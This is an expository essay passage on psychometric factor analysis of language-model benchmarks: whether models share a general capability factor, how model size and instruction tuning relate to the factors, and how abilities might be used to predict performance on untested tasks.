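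The most obvious difference is that only Burnell and colleagues directly tested how well a model predicts running text. Their four language-modelling tasks have an average correlation of just 0.38 with the other 23, as calculated from the published table. Without those four, the mean correlation rises from 0.56 to about 0.62, and the lower limit for the first component rises from 58 to about 63 per cent. So text prediction accounts for the language-modelling factor but only part of the gap between this study and the later ones, because 0.62 is still well below 0.73.

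The remaining gap is partly due to how similar the other tasks are. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from MMLU, which counts as a single task in the 2023 study. Two tests of multiple-choice exam questions from the same source will correlate partly because of their format. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests cover a narrow range and that this may have inflated the general factor.

The number of tasks also affects how many factors an analysis finds, for reasons that have little to do with language models. To pass the eigenvalue rule, a dimension must account for more of the variance than a single task contributes. That threshold is 2.3 per cent of the total with 44 tasks and 20 per cent with five, so a modest second ability can easily pass in the larger set but has almost no chance in the smaller one. A factor also normally needs three tasks of its own, so five benchmarks can't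 properly support two separate factors, however specialised the models are.

Parallel analysis is stricter than the eigenvalue rule because it keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. When one dimension accounts for most of the variance, little remains for the next, and a real but smaller factor may fail this test. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but the one-factor model didn't fit. The single factor found across 156 models may likewise be the dominant factor, with smaller ones left undetected.

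The choice of models can make the results look more like one general ability or more like several. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will show high correlations, because the weak ones do badly at everything and the strong ones do well. This is why Krakauer's component is larger when he pools the periods than within most of them. The 2023 sample also covered a wide range, but its two outlying davinci models weakened the correlation between reasoning and comprehension.

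Together, the later studies make it very likely that ordinary question-answering, mathematics and coding benchmarks share a large general factor. They don't overturn the finding that one factor is too few for the 27 tasks, so the 2023 study is right that capabilities are "not monolithic" in the narrowest sense. But Burnell and colleagues didn't test whether language models have a general factor, so the study doesn't support readers who took it to mean that there is none.

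### What a general factor would mean

Even an undisputed general factor wouldn't have to be a general ability. Andrew Conway, one of the four researchers behind the 2023 study, has argued this about people. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kristof Kovacs and Conway proposed that each test item draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to the material, while others, such as controlling attention, are needed for many kinds of test. Tests correlate because they share some of these processes. A weakness in a widely used process lowers scores on many kinds of test, and strengths in other processes can't fully make up for it. On this view, the general factor, g, only summarizes the correlations and doesn't cause anything.

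A simple calculation shows how overlap can do the work of a common cause. Suppose there are ten unrelated processes, equally variable, and each test score is the sum of six of them, picked at random. Two tests will share 3.6 processes on average, so their scores will correlate at an average of 3.6 / 6 = 0.60. That is slightly more than the 0.56 among the 27 tasks, although no process in the example affects every test. (This version is closer to an older theory by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Kovacs and Conway don't suppose that tests pick their processes at random.)

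Burnell and colleagues use the same idea, that complex tasks tend to need several abilities at once, to explain why their three factors correlate. But process overlap theory predicts that a general factor will appear in the statistics, and it gives no reason to expect three factors without a general one above them. If "not monolithic" is a claim about causes, factor analysis can't show whether it is true, because one common cause and many overlapping processes can produce the same correlations.

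Krakauer points out that language models learn from much the same internet text, that each is built to improve on its predecessors, and that developers work toward known benchmarks. Scores on unrelated tasks could rise together simply because newer models are better at everything, a possibility with no close human counterpart. He tested this by subtracting from each score the part predicted by a straight-line trend in release date. On five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress over time explains some of the general factor but not most of it. The effects of shared training text and model size are harder to subtract, and Kearns thinks a dominant factor may really be measuring model size.

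A related problem is that some models in the sample may be adapted from the same base model. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 per cent of the models they had downloaded, but their last and largest cut was based on the models' sizes and how similar their names were. Two versions of the same base model could therefore both remain if their developers gave them very different names. The 591 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases, which makes the 65.6 per cent less precise than the sample size suggests.

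A general factor also doesn't measure how general any particular model is. It means that models that do better on one task tend to do better on others, which could be true even if all of them had the same large gaps. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues proposed measuring generality separately, for one system at a time. They defined capability as how much a system can do across levels of difficulty, and generality as how evenly it does so. A fully general system succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond that. For example, a model that solves all tasks up to level 5 out of 10 and none above is far more general than one that solves half the tasks at each level, even though both solve the same number. Factor analysis can't make this distinction, because it describes only how a population of models varies.

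Besides the factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one part, visual pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Both figures are rough because the sample was so small, but the low one suggests that a factor can look general simply because the benchmarks leave out the tasks on which models would rank differently.

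A further question is whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and check it by testing whether the same factor model, with the same loadings, fits both groups. For personality questionnaires, the results so far are discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models filled in a standard human questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and the five personality factors found in people didn't appear, even where the usual index of reliability looked acceptable.

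Ability tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing distorts their results less, and the failure may not carry over to them. But studies already label the same test differently. Burnell and colleagues classify HellaSwag as domain knowledge, Ilić and Gignac classify it as fluid reasoning, and Maimon and colleagues classify it as general language understanding. None of the five studies compared the loadings of the same tests in models and in people, which would be needed to show that a "reasoning" factor in language models corresponds to the human ability of that name.

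## Model size, shorter benchmarks and prediction

If comprehension, reasoning and language modelling are separate abilities, a change to a model should be able to affect one more than another. Burnell and colleagues looked for signs of this by correlating the factor scores with three properties of the models. Figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Factor | Log of model size | Instruction tuning | Training length |
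|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.54) | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.44) |
| Language modelling | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) | −0.50 (−0.72 to −0.17) | 0.11 (−0.36 to 0.54) |
| Reasoning | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.69) | 0.08 (−0.38 to 0.52) |

The last column is uninformative because the paper lists a training length for only 19 of the 29 models, and the longest is little more than twice the shortest. By comparison, the largest model has about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. Burnell and colleagues concluded from the other two columns that size matters more for comprehension than for the other abilities, and that a change that improves one ability may impair another.

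### Does size matter more for comprehension?

The intervals for the correlations with size overlap widely, but this doesn't rule out a difference, because all three correlations come from the same models. Williams's test, which accounts for this, also shows no clear difference. Applied to the printed figures, it gives a p-value of about 0.18 for comprehension against reasoning and 0.17 for comprehension against language modelling. If size were equally correlated with all three, gaps at least this large would still appear in roughly one sample in six.

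However, some of the sizes are wrong. The paper lists GPT-3 ada, babbage and curie at about two to eight times the sizes in HELM's table, and gives their instruction-tuned versions the same inflated sizes. Several of these models are among the worst at comprehension, so overstating their sizes lowers the correlation.

The effect of this correction can be estimated from the published factor scores, assuming that the tuned versions are as large as the originals. With the listed sizes, the correlations are 0.77 for comprehension, 0.50 for language modelling and 0.54 for reasoning. The paper gives 0.70 for comprehension, so the original calculation may have used slightly different sizes. With HELM's sizes, the correlations become 0.86, 0.63 and 0.52, and Williams's test gives p-values of about 0.03 for comprehension against language modelling and 0.003 for comprehension against reasoning, which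 strengthens the paper's claim.

The comparison with reasoning still needs care, because about half the models have almost the same reasoning score. A test that both small and medium-sized models fail can't show whether the medium-sized ones are better.

### Does tuning trade one ability for another?

Instruction-tuned models tend to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. This may be a trade-off caused by tuning, but the tuned models also differ from the others in developer, size and date. The next table compares each tuned model with an untuned one from the same developer and of the same listed size, which removes some of these differences. It gives the change in factor score, in standard deviations, calculated from the published scores.

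| Untuned and tuned model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada, text-ada-001 | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| GPT-3 babbage, text-babbage-001 | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3 curie, text-curie-001 | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 davinci, text-davinci-002 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +3.13 |
| Cohere medium (November 2022), Command 6.1B | +0.71 | −0.31 | +0.12 |
| Cohere xlarge (November 2022), Command 52B | +0.42 | −0.44 | +0.51 |

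Only the two Cohere pairs show the trade-off. With tuning, the three small OpenAI models got worse at language modelling and barely improved at reasoning, while the large one improved greatly at reasoning and got no worse at language modelling. The correlations for the whole sample combine these different cases into what looks like one pattern. The most consistent result in the table is that the tuned model is better at comprehension in all six pairs, but tuning has no clear correlation with comprehension across the whole sample, partly because three of the eight tuned models are so small.

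Even matched pairs can't isolate the effect of tuning, since a developer may change other things between releases. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) addresses a broader version of this problem, using over 1,500 models and six benchmarks. Most models on public leaderboards are adapted from a few base models, and a strong base can raise scores on every benchmark. Suppose all the models adapted from one base score around 30 on two tests, and all those adapted from another score around 60. Scores on the two tests will correlate strongly across the whole sample, even if they are unrelated among models that share a base.

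Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the descendants of four base models separately. They assumed that the same abilities underlie the benchmarks in every group, but that the strength of the links between abilities can vary between groups. They found a chain of three abilities, in which general problem solving influences instruction following, and instruction following influences advanced mathematics. When they added two more base models, only the link from instruction following to mathematics remained, and the first ability became a contrast between general reasoning and instruction following.

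They also tested that link by training three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. Some apparent gains in mathematics may therefore come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical ability. An experiment like this is much better evidence about the effects of tuning than any correlation between finished models, though this one included only three models.

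### Factors that stand for size

Kearns argues that in factor analysis of language models, size is likely to be mistaken for an ability. Larger models do better on nearly every task, and if the factor model doesn't include size, this shared improvement must appear as a factor. He suspects that the 2023 comprehension factor is an example. The corrected sizes give his suspicion some support, since log size has a correlation of 0.86 with the comprehension scores and so accounts for about 73 per cent of their variance.

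Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds model size to the ordinary model, which estimates each factor from the scores alone. Each factor equals a weight times the log of the language model's size, plus a remainder for whatever else makes it better or worse. The factors then determine the task scores, and each task keeps its own error term. Kearns also replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near a perfect score.

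Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. In the ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks share. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor only appeared because of differences in model size.

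His own results indicate that the S-shaped curve, not the information about size, broke up the dominant factor. When he fitted a version with the curve but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as in the structured version.

Adding model size to the curved version made absolute fit slightly worse (RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068) but improved the Akaike and Bayesian criteria, which weigh fit against the number of parameters. The three main factors in the structured version still follow size fairly closely, as one would expect if size helps produce them.

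A factor's correlation with model size is also a poor reason to call it illusory. Years of schooling predict vocabulary, but vocabulary is not just a stand-in for schooling. Size could likewise be a cause of general ability. Kearns's warning is still useful to anyone who wants to know what information a factor adds to a parameter count.

### A shorter benchmark

The 2023 paper's first practical proposal is to replace dozens of tasks with a few for each ability. The published loadings imply that GSM8K alone correlates at 0.98 with the reasoning factor, The Pile at 0.96 with language modelling and HellaSwag at 0.95 with comprehension. Within the paper's own sample of 29 models, these three tasks would rank the models on the three factors almost as well as all 27 tasks.

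Later projects have gone further by selecting individual questions instead of whole tasks. The best known is probably metabench, from 2024, which keeps less than 3 per cent of the questions in six popular benchmarks. From these, its developers could estimate a model's overall score on the full set with a typical error of under one percentage point.

A shorter benchmark saves work only when it repeats a measurement that someone has already made in full. The choice of tasks depends on how existing models differ, and tasks that don't fit the pattern are dropped first. LSAT, for example, would be dropped because it fits the three factors poorly. Leaving it out was reasonable while most models were guessing on it. Once models can solve logic puzzles, LSAT might reveal differences that no other task does, and a short benchmark chosen in 2023 would miss them.

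Burnell and colleagues were aware of the tension. They also took their result as a sign that HELM's tasks cover only three abilities and that evaluators need new kinds of tasks.

### Predicting untested tasks

The second, more ambitious proposal is to use estimates of a model's abilities to predict its performance on new tasks. Burnell et al. write that this could be done "provided we know what abilities the untested tasks are likely to require". They didn't try it, and identifying those abilities is the hard part.

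One way to meet it is to learn what a new task requires from models that have already attempted the task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 base models from 21 families. They reduced eight standard benchmarks to three principal components, which explained about 97 per cent of the variance. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

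Finding three components does not confirm the 2023 result, because their content is different. The 97 per cent also partly reflects the small number of benchmarks. With eight benchmarks, the first three components must explain at least 37.5 per cent of the standardised variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated, compared with 11 per cent for 27 tasks.

What Ruan and colleagues added was a link from these components to computing power on one side and to new tasks on the other:

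- capabilities = θ × log(training compute) + ν
- log-odds of error on a new task = β × capabilities + α

Each family of models has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The values of β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate them from many families at once, including models whose compute is secret.

When the log-odds of success rise steadily with compute, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 2, four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, might succeed 2, 12, 50 and 88 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only the first two might think the task was out of reach, and the ability might seem to have appeared suddenly if they tested only the last two.

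Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed such curves and could be predicted from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that require a series of actions. Predicting the performance of stronger models is a much more demanding test than fitting known scores, and these results are the best evidence that a few capability measures can be useful for prediction.

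Kearns ran a similar test on his 19 tasks. He withheld one task at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the withheld task using the lowest 80 per cent of its scores, and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The mean squared error, on a log-odds scale, averaged 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his structured model.

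The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a single task (working out what time of day a person was free) accounts for about 70 per cent of it. More importantly, scores on other tasks predicted performance on a new task far better than model size did.

Both methods still need some models to have attempted the new task. The alternative is to examine the task itself and work out what it requires. In 2025 Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues presented ADeLe, a system that rates individual questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge they demand. Researchers can compare those ratings with a model's ability profile to predict how it will do on a question that no model has attempted. This is closer to the idea in the 2023 paper, but the abilities come from rating scales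 written in advance, not from factor analysis.

### What a forecaster can use

A single number summarizes a model's capabilities well enough for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score and predicts individual benchmark scores very well. This fits the large general factor found in the later samples. A forecaster can use such an index to estimate roughly how a much stronger model will do on ordinary benchmarks, with little loss of accuracy.

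The index is less helpful for choosing between models of similar overall strength. Epoch AI found a second dimension after removing the general one, and nicknamed it after Anthropic's Claude models. An average can also hide differences between models in the 2023 sample. GPT-J and Cohere's smaller Command model both have about six billion parameters, and their average scores across the three factors are nearly equal, at 0.01 and −0.08. But Command is 1.4 standard deviations better at comprehension, and GPT-J is 1.7 standard deviations better at language modelling.

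Forecasts over time need a measure of absolute performance, which factor analysis doesn't provide. Factor scores have a mean of zero by construction, so if every model gained 20 points on every task, the correlations, loadings and factor scores would all stay the same.

Differences between models at one time need not match how models change over time. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. Similarly, models that are good at mathematics may also be good at summarising, yet a new training method could improve only their mathematics. Burnell and colleagues hoped that studying current and past systems would reveal a lot about future ones. That requires tracking performance on the same tasks across successive generations of models, as Krakauer tried to do with very small samples.

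Observational scaling laws help with forecasting because they connect capabilities to compute, but forecasters still have to guess how much compute future developers will use and how efficiently. A new training method can change θ and ν for the next model family by an amount that can't be determined from existing families.

### Starting from human faculties

Ryan Burnell later moved to Google DeepMind, where he and new colleagues took almost the opposite approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten faculties drawn from research on human cognition. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Reasoning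 is the only one of the three abilities found in 2023 that appears on the list by name.

The 2023 study derived abilities from correlations among the tasks already in HELM, whereas the 2026 framework defines the abilities first, with tests then designed to match. These tests should isolate one faculty each, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that models can't learn the answers in training. According to the framework, existing benchmarks are insufficient because they leave large gaps and many of the good ones are public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. A factor analysis of HELM could not have found most of these, because HELM barely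 tests them.

In the 2023 analysis, a model's standing depended on the other 28 models in the sample. Under the proposed framework, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests, and a model's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. Adding or removing a model doesn't change this score, so it can show progress over time, at least until models outperform everyone.

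The framework doesn't establish that the ten faculties are separate abilities in AI systems. Its designers call them a hypothesis and expect that some aspects of human cognition may not apply to machines. Kearns goes further and argues that applying whole theories of human ability to AI is misguided, because people don't have parameter counts and don't train on the test questions. Factor analysis could help settle this once the new tests exist. If the attention tests correlate no more closely with one another than with the memory tests, then attention and memory are not distinct abilities in the models tested, even if psychologists can clearly separate them in people.
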